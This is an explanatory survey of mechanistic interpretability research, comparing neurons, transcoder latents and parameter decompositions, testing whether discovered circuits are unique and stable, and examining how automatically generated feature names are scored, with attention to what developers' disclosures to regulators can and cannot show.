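Part of the difference may come from the latents' random starting directions. In the TopK transcoders, latents that match no neuron tend to stay close to these directions, with a median cosine of 0.48 between start and finish. Two runs start from unrelated directions, so latents that barely move are unlikely to match across runs. In the JumpReLU run, most active latents moved far from where they started.

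A developer can also partly control how much its list of latents resembles the model's neurons by choosing where the latents start in training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started every latent near a neuron, the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss sooner.

### What neurons can and cannot replace

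Other evidence also favours the neuron. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied methods designed for transcoders directly to neurons, which in some settings gave circuits as small and as faithful to the model as those made of learned latents. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) treated strongly active neurons as if they were an SAE's latents and compared the two on standard benchmarks. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the result as a match, though the "nearly" in the paper's title makes it a slightly weaker claim.

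Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and adjusted the MLP's output with one trained linear map. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than replacing the MLP with a transcoder did, even though the neurons rebuilt the layer's output less accurately. They also looked for the single unit that best detected each of 113 properties of a text, such as its sentiment or language. Neurons did better on average in all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

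These results seem to conflict with work by Paulo and colleagues in 2025, who found that learned latents score as more interpretable than neurons. A sorting test helps to reconcile them. A language model sees ten excerpts that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, then assigns a new excerpt to one of the two units. The model sorted excerpts about as well for neurons as for latents when they came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range. A neuron can therefore be polysemantic overall and still have a clear meaning when it is strongly active. A developer that names a neuron would need to give the range of activations to which the name applies.

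Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons with pairs of words such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each of 1,500 such pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder latent and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the pair, then checked whether the text that activated each one most contained it. It did for 75.6% of the latents and practically none of the neurons. Neurons could still separate texts with the pair from similar texts without it, with an average score of 0.988. A unit can therefore help to detect something without being specific to it, so a good detection score is not enough to justify naming the unit after what it detects.

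The advantage varies with the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, the share was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, but 2.6% for an ordinary one that separated the texts equally well. The advantage may also shrink in newer models. Most leading open models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs and so have far more neurons. In one mixture of experts, Gemma 4 26B, the share for neurons was 20.1%. However, the main results on neuron features come from conventional models.

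Transcoders are also more useful in early layers, where neuron features are scarcer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron features make up at most a third of the latents in early-layer circuits, and suspect that neurons there may be more polysemantic.

In two case studies, the methods identified the same unit and the same behaviour, at least for the clearest examples. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the matching neuron features in three transcoders and found that these were the only latents with a strong effect on addition. Removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

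The other case concerns latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the model's position in a line of text, which helps it predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar latents in Gemma 3 4B, and seven of the eight cleanest in one layer tracked a single neuron. With a looser filter across all layers, only 27 of 142 such latents were neuron features.

### Splitting the weights

Unlike a transcoder, parameter decomposition keeps the model's own weights and splits them into parts. In 2025, researchers introduced two versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, and tested them mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a third version to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

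The method writes each table of weights *W* as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, from the layer's input and writes one direction, $\mathbf{u}_c$, to its output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

Many sums would satisfy this equation, so the method adds conditions. One is that the model should need as few subcomponents as possible at a time. To encourage this, training pushes down estimates of each subcomponent's causal importance for each token. A second network makes these estimates, which range from 0 if the model can do without the subcomponent to 1 if it cannot.

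To keep the estimates accurate, training also switches off the subcomponents estimated to be unneeded, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. The stochastic version randomly chose which combinations of subcomponents to switch off. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the combinations that change the predictions most.

Requiring the model to work with any combination of unneeded pieces left on rules out some misleading decompositions. Suppose a model has one mechanism of strength 1 and uses it for both weekdays and months. A decomposition could split it into a weekday piece of strength 1, a month piece of strength 1 and a remainder of −1, which add up to the right total. On a sentence about Tuesday, the weekday piece alone gives the right output. But leaving on only the month piece with it doubles the output, and leaving on only the remainder with it reduces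 the output to zero, so this decomposition fails the requirement.

The last condition is that each subcomponent must be simple. It can read from only one direction and write to only one, and a further penalty on frequent use makes it less likely to combine unrelated functions. Researchers can group subcomponents that the model tends to need together into larger parameter components, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents are interpretable individually.

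The researchers gave the method 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight tables. About 10,000 ended up in use, and an average token needed 205. Running on only the subcomponents with some causal importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The protection against damaging combinations was limited, as the predictions survived a short search for the worst combination fairly well but collapsed under a longer one.

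### Parameter components against latents and heads

Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter decomposition with transcoders trained on the same model. With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition preserved the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they also trained the transcoders on the model's final output. The best of these transcoders raised the prediction loss by only 0.18 when inserted as in training, but by about 3 when inserted differently. Parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 either way, which suggests that its results depend less on the test arrangement.

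The researchers also used an intruder test, in which a language model is given several texts that activate a unit and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. When they ignored weak causal importances, subcomponents scored about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders.

The clearest difference is in the number of units each method uses. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every available latent. A count of subcomponents would therefore depend much less on a setting chosen by the developer than a count of transcoder latents would.

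Runs with different seeds can produce a similar number of subcomponents without producing the same ones. Between seeds, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read from and 0.48 for the directions they write to. The average was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and 0.44 for transcoders trained on the final output.

A whole subcomponent is harder to match than either of its directions, because the cosine between two subcomponents is the product of the cosines between their corresponding directions. If both pairs of directions have a cosine of 0.7, the subcomponents have a cosine of 0.49. The average for whole subcomponents was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for random starting values. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that many different decompositions are equally faithful to the model.

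In the model's second layer, one attention head attends mostly to the previous token, and a report based on heads would call it the previous-token head. The decomposition instead attributes this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents with substantial weight in several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect. Both accounts describe the same behaviour, but a report that named only the one head would leave out part of the mechanism.

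### Tying the weights to activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to narrow down the ways of splitting the weights. Its method trains a list of latents and a list of weight components together. Each latent switches one component on when it is active and off otherwise. The latents have to reconstruct the model's activations, and the components have to reproduce the output of the weight table. Every component therefore has a matching latent, but the method again requires choosing a dictionary size.

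In this framework, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, because its encoder direction is what a component reads and its decoder direction is what the component writes. The distinction between latents and parameter components therefore depends partly on how the model is described.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on one weight table each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. They trained a separate SAE on the table's output so that they could compare the components with latents that had not been trained alongside them. They then paired 200 components with the latents each appeared to affect most. A language model compared the texts that activate each member of a pair, and gave 3 points if the meanings were similar, 2 if it was uncertain and 1 if they were different. The researchers subtracted the average score of random pairs, so a score of zero is no better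 than chance and the maximum possible score is 2.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components tied to activations | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

The components tied to activations agree with the independent latents better than chance, though only modestly on Gemma, and no better than a transcoder's latents do. Bushnaq and colleagues' method did poorly here, with intruder scores close to chance on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they applied it to one weight table per model instead of all of them at once. Even so, their results are a reason not to assume that the method will find interpretable subcomponents in larger models as it did in the small one.

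Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a well-known circuit that the model uses to choose between two names. They found components that fit the roles earlier researchers had given to particular attention heads, though the fit was imperfect. In one head, a component responded to words that follow any name, whereas the established account requires a signal for words that follow one particular name.

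### Representations the model can put into words

Another way to choose a unit is by what the model could say about its own processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a technique called the Jacobian lens to find the representations that Claude is ready to put into words at a given moment, which they collectively call the J-space. The unit is a space whose contents are labeled with words and change from moment to moment.

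The experiments tested whether the J-space has five properties taken from global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its processing widely available for reporting and reasoning. Anthropic reports that the contents of the J-space affect Claude's performance on some tasks, even though they are smaller in magnitude than its other representations. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

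When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. A disclosure limited to the J-space would therefore leave out most of the model's processing, including anything that influences its behaviour but that it cannot put into words.

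In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. The two neuroscientists wrote their commentary after several exchanges with an Anthropic researcher, and the company revised its report partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is closer to a peer review than to an independent replication. The experiments support the claim that the J-space plays a part in reasoning, but they don't show whether an SAE or a parameter decomposition would divide it into the same units.

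### Agreement on the unit and on the behaviour

Transcoders and parameter decompositions both learn to reproduce what the model computes, so it is unsurprising that both can imitate its behaviour. Agreement between them is more informative when removing the parts that each method picks out damages the same ability, as with addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Two developers could compare the results of such removals even if one counted neurons and the other latents.

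| Methods compared | Same model? | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents and neurons (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Yes, for each of 13 transcoders | Unit: both cosines above 0.7 | Matching latents carry 14% to 59% of activity in the second half of the layers |
| Transcoder latents and addition neurons (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Yes | Unit and behaviour: matching directions, then removal | Accuracy falls from 94.3% to 30.6% |
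| Line-position latents in Claude and in Gemma (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | No | Behaviour: activity peaks at certain positions in a line | Similar pattern in both models |
| Circuits of neurons and of learned latents (Arora and colleagues) | Yes | Behaviour: size and faithfulness of the circuit | Equally good in some settings |
| Parameter subcomponents and transcoder latents (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Yes | Behaviour: prediction loss for a given number of active parts | Better method depends on training and test arrangement |
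| Parameter subcomponents and attention heads (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Yes | Unit and behaviour: location of the weights, then removal | Same behaviour, but spread over several heads |
| Components tied to activations and SAE latents (Cao and colleagues) | Yes, for each of three models | Unit: similarity of meaning, from 0 (chance) to at most 2 | 0.30 to 1.02 |

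## Circuits: how many fit, and whether they recur

If removing a set of parts damages an ability, the model was probably using those parts, but a different set might account for the ability just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a model is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuits are identifiable, using networks small enough for a computer to search through every candidate.

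### Every circuit in a tiny network

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Many researchers look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in the network, ran each one as if the rest of the network did not exist, and measured its circuit error. This is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree:

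$$\text{circuit error} = 1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\{S(x)=g(x)\}$$

Here *X* is the set of test inputs, *S*(*x*) is the circuit's output and *g*(*x*) is the full network's. Eighty-five circuits had zero error. The researchers then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND (on if both inputs are 1) or OR (on if at least one is). They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

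A made-up two-neuron network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. For inputs A and B, neuron 1 computes ReLU(A + B), neuron 2 computes ReLU(2A + 2B − 1), and the output is three times neuron 1's value minus twice neuron 2's.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Reading a neuron as a gate requires choosing a threshold above which it counts as on. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron 1 is an OR gate, and with a threshold of 1.5 it is an AND gate. Neuron 2 can also be either. XOR is on when OR is on and AND is off, so either neuron could be the OR and the other the AND, and both readings fit every row of the table.

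Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for the neurons that might carry it out. They check the match with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input (the source), record a neuron's activation, and insert it while the network processes another input (the base). They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of all pairs of inputs for which the outputs agree:

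$$\text{interchange accuracy}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf{1}\{A_s(b)=N_s(b)\}$$

Here, *n* is the number of possible inputs, and $A_s(b)$ and $N_s(b)$ are the outputs of the algorithm and the network on base *b* after the swap from source *s*.

This test distinguishes the two readings of the invented network. With "both 0" as the base and "both 1" as the source, swapping neuron 1 gives an output of 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. If neuron 1 is the OR gate, the algorithm has OR on and AND off, so it also gives 1. If neuron 1 is the AND gate, the algorithm has AND on and OR off, so it gives 0. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, swapping neuron 1 gives an interchange accuracy of 1 when it is read as the OR gate and 0.375 when it is read as the AND gate.

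However, Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the XOR network and found mappings with perfect interchange accuracy for both, so the measure did not single out one explanation. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, meaning perfect mappings that no larger perfect mapping contains.

These totals overstate how many truly different explanations there are. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect mappings. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and another combines "both" with "neither", but the two are the same computation with 0 and 1 swapped, and they use the same neurons. Other differences have practical consequences: either of two neurons in that network could serve as the OR gate, which would matter to anyone who wanted to switch the gate off.

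As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity. The number fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. Language models perform many tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations of each task than the toy networks do, but the levelling off gives little reason to expect just one.

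Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be combined with all of the earlier layers to form a circuit for the full network, so it has at least that many. The network is still very small by current standards, and the researchers accept that the problem may not carry over to language models. But they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

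### When the mapping does the work

In a large model, the information for one step of an algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so researchers transform a layer's activations with an alignment map before they swap anything. The map is nearly always linear, so it can rotate or stretch the activation space but not bend it.

Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange tests, does not require the map between network and algorithm to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if the map can be non-linear. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then in effect recognise the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself, whatever the network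 was doing.

Their experiments support this. In one task, indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John were at the market, and John handed an apple to" with "Mary". With flexible maps, language models with random, untrained weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the algorithm, even though they cannot do the task. A perfect score therefore means little unless the developer also reports what kind of map it used. The map's complexity is also informative, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on.

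Linear maps avoid the problem only by assuming that models store information linearly, and researchers disagree about how safe that assumption is. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a variable in an algorithm. Both papers cite Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circles, but the 2025 paper treats their features as linear features with several dimensions. If that paper is right, a rule that allowed only linear maps would lose little for now.

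### How activation patching scores a part

Because nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, researchers score each part separately and keep the parts with the highest scores. The standard method is activation patching, which works for attention heads, neurons, latents and the connections between them.

It needs two prompts that differ in one important way. For the sentence about Mary and John, the corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Charlie", so that nothing points to Mary any more. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one part the activation it had on the corrupted prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a part *e* as

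$$S(e)=Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big)-Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

where *x* is the clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted one, $M_e$ is the part's activation, and *Y* measures the behaviour, for instance how far the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If that preference is 3.0 normally and 1.8 after the patch, the part scores −1.2. The researcher averages each part's scores over many pairs of prompts and builds the circuit from the parts with the largest averages, ignoring the sign.

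Every step involves a choice. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that measuring the behaviour by probabilities instead of logits (the raw scores behind them) can reverse the ranking of important parts. Corrupted prompts can also push activations outside their normal range and produce misleading scores. High scores alone are not enough to define a circuit. A researcher should also check that it is minimal, meaning that removing any one part makes it worse.

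Exact patching requires running the model separately for every connection and every example. Most studies therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in an activation. A common method, EAP-IG, averages these gradients over a series of steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

### Whether the same circuit comes back

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeated the search on different data to see how much the circuits changed in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 72, the index is 72/128, or 0.56. The last column of the table converts the averages in this way, assuming circuits of equal size.

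| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Share of connections in common |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 72% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 89% |

The first row comes from 100 bootstrap resamples, each made by drawing examples at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. Resampling is meant to imitate collecting fresh data, so it is odd that actual fresh data gave much more stable circuits. The averages for paraphrasing also leave out one of the three tasks, subject-verb agreement, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

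Part of the instability comes from the model. On GPT-2 Small, the exact score of a typical connection varied between examples by about half its average. The gradient-based estimates of that score varied by more than their average, so estimating adds noise.

Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. In one version of Llama, two settings for indirect object identification gave circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.071. One circuit had nine connections and the other had six, and they shared only one. Each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so neither was a good explanation of it. The result for a task about comparing years is more troubling, because the circuits had lower errors, about 20%, and their index was still as low as 0.086.

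Méloux, Portet and Peyrard do not claim that this proves non-identifiability. Noisy data can also make circuits differ between samples. More data or better estimates would reduce that variation, but no amount of data would narrow the choice to one circuit if several really do fit equally well. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their own average was 0.561, well below that threshold.

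Better scoring does help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identifies a flaw in EAP-IG, which multiplies a connection's total change by its average gradient. Suppose the input moves from corrupted to clean in three equal steps, during which a connection's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The output rises by the same amount as the activation in the first and last steps but doesn't change in the middle one, so the connection's true contribution is 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets about 1.1. It would therefore rank this connection above one that contributes 1.

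Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives the correct 2/3. The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 examples from a set of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each pair of samples. In four models of different sizes, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Some of the variation between samples therefore comes from a fixable flaw in the method used to find the circuits.

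### One task, several mechanisms

Circuits found with CEAP still varied with the wording of the prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher built their prompts from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for different words, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the two.

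The separation was less extreme in 12 small models trained on computer code. The average Jaccard index between circuits for different templates of the same task ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, well above the index of about 0.03 expected for two random circuits of that size. Some of these models had most of their weights fixed at zero, which tends to make circuits smaller, but they still used different circuits for different templates.

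One example shows how this can affect control. The researchers tested a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" on a second prompt, "The teachers the parent", where the next verb belongs to "the parent". The full model preferred the correct verb form by 12 percentage points. When only the circuit from the first prompt responded to the second, the model preferred the wrong form by 22 points. This is a single pair of prompts, and the circuit found on the second prompt worked reasonably well on the first.

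Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in endless ways. A later comparison suggests this depends on the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit from one reproduced the model's behaviour on the other.

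| Task | Worked both ways | Worked one way | Worked neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a named box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Sequence completion seems to rely on much the same mechanism across the variations the researchers tested. On the box task, results depended heavily on the object's position. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit for the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on questions about that object, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

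Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. An auditor who wants to know whether a reported circuit applies to new wording would learn more by running it on that wording than by comparing lists of connections.

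Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can look like one mechanism when it is two. They mixed addition and box problems in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found reproduced 92% of the model's behaviour on addition and 70% on boxes, in each case at least as much as the circuit found on that task alone. But the addition circuit was useless for boxes, and the box circuit reproduced only 12% of the behaviour on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

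A developer could therefore report a single "deception circuit" with good test results, even though the examples in its dataset rely on two or three unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses that still need testing.

### The dispute over group operations

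In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways to reorder five cards form a group. Several teams have trained small networks to take two operations from a group and predict the result of combining them, and have published different explanations of how the networks do it.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks use representations, which turn each operation into a table of numbers so that combining two operations becomes multiplying their tables. A year later, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and argued that it uses cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of operations, such as all the reorderings that put a particular card on top.

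Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in the networks' weights that both teams had missed. If four cards, for example, are placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, every reordering of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. The weights contain sets of points like these corners. The tables of the 2023 account carry out the rotations and reflections, and the reorderings that take one given corner to another form a coset, so the two earlier accounts each describe part of the structure.

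They then tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs. A computer program uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network. For each pair of operations, the program calculates how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network and how much the real network could differ from the idealised one. If the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right about that pair. If the explanation is poor, the possible difference is large and the program can't guarantee much.

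For networks trained on five cards, the new explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every pair. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the team could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, although the team built the proofs itself and most of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee.

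Lan and colleagues point out that both earlier papers had passed peer review, and they call for a standard way to audit such claims. The case is somewhat encouraging because a stricter test settled a question that the networks' answers alone could not. But with five cards there are only 14,400 pairs of operations, each with one correct answer known from mathematics. Language models have no such list of inputs and correct answers on which to base a proof.

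### Whether uniqueness matters

Some researchers reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. In an earlier dispute over interventions on subspaces, Makelov and colleagues argued that these interventions can activate pathways the model does not normally use, and so give a false picture of how it works. Defenders answered, among other things, that the method's explanations still allow prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues say the disagreement eased once both sides made clear what they wanted an explanation for.

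Others want criteria strict enough to rule out rival explanations. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in the toy networks, and it would be strange to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. Researchers could also require it to pass several independent kinds of test. Even then, more than one explanation may remain. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

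Prediction and control are enough for a regulator that wants to know whether a safeguard works. If a developer says that suppressing a circuit stops its model from giving instructions for a weapon, it doesn't matter that suppressing another circuit would have worked too. The regulator needs a test on wordings and variants that the developer did not use to find the circuit.

A claim that an ability is gone needs the stricter criteria. The XOR network contained 85 circuits, each of which could compute XOR on its own, so disabling one might leave another that still works. The developer would have to show that the parts outside the circuit cannot produce the behaviour, and a high score for the circuit itself is no evidence of that.

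Claims about a model's reasons need testing against rival explanations only where those explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose a developer says its model refuses certain requests because it recognises that they are harmful, while a critic thinks it reacts to a few words. Both explanations may fit every prompt in the developer's test. But they predict different responses to harmful requests that avoid those words and to harmless requests that contain them, so a regulator can ask for a test on those prompts. If two explanations lead to the same predictions for every input and every intervention that anyone can try, a regulator has no practical reason to choose between them.

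## Testing the names given to features

Readers of a disclosure usually see only a latent's name, such as "strategic manipulation" in Anthropic's system card. For most latents, one language model writes the name and another checks it, because a dictionary has too many entries for people to read.

### How a latent gets its name

The researcher first runs a large body of text through the model and the dictionary, and collects the passages that activate the latent most. A language model called the explainer reads these passages and describes what they have in common. A second language model, the judge, then uses the description to predict how the latent responds to passages the explainer has not seen. The description's score depends on how well the predictions match the recorded activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave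 the explainer up to 15 passages per latent and the judge 100, half of which activated the latent.

The judge's task comes in three main versions. In detection, it decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. In simulation, it predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scores the yes-or-no versions by balanced accuracy:

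$$\text{BA}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr{}_{+}[\text{yes}]+\Pr{}_{-}[\text{no}]\right)$$

The first term is the share of activating examples to which the judge answers yes, and the second is the share of non-activating examples to which it answers no. A judge that always answers yes scores 0.5.

The three versions can give the same description very different scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a latent in Gemma 2 9B whose description scored 0.9 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection, because it was specific about the words but too vague about their context. Another description scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. A published score therefore means little unless the developer says which test produced it.

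### How a wrong name can pass

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to mentions of two unrelated things, Socrates and Los Angeles, and fires on only about 0.01% of tokens. If the judge sees 100 random passages of 20 tokens each, there is about an 82% chance that none of them activates the latent. In that case, a judge that always answers no would be right every time, and the test would not show whether the description is accurate.

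Deliberately choosing passages that activate the feature solves that problem, but the result still depends on which passages the researcher chooses. Suppose Socrates and Los Angeles each account for half of the activations, Socrates always produces the stronger ones, and one random passage in 50 is about ancient philosophy. The explainer receives only the strongest examples, so none of them involve Los Angeles. The table shows how three descriptions would score if a judge applied them perfectly.

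| Description | 100 random passages, none activating | 50 strongest and 50 random | 50 from the whole range and 50 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| "Ancient philosophy" | 98% | 99% | 74% |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last test detects the missing trigger. Even on that test, a description that misses half of what activates the latent gets a score of 0.75, above the 0.7 that Korznikov and colleagues treat as highly interpretable.

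The description "ancient philosophy" is far too broad, but its score drops by only a point or two because random passages rarely come close to the subject. Passages about Plato would expose the mistake. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports the same problem in a test where a language model wrote new texts meant to activate a latent. Adding the automatic description to the prompt made the texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

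The third description is accurate, but the latent does not represent a single concept. A list of unrelated triggers can score high because the score measures only how well a description predicts when the latent fires. If a developer shortens such a description to one word for a summary, the score does not apply to the shortened version.

### Scores that do not depend on the name

A judge can also score well because of how the researcher prepared the examples. Chen studied 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random GPT-2 latents. Neuronpedia cuts its passages around the token with the strongest activation, so that token was in the middle in 91.3% of the activating examples. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had served as judges.

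Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating examples fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the judges. But a second rule, which only counts the marks regardless of position, scored 0.969.

These results don't show that the judges used the shortcut. In the few examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the judges rarely made the same mistake. But when the rule alone gets most of the examples right, a high score on them cannot establish that the description is good.

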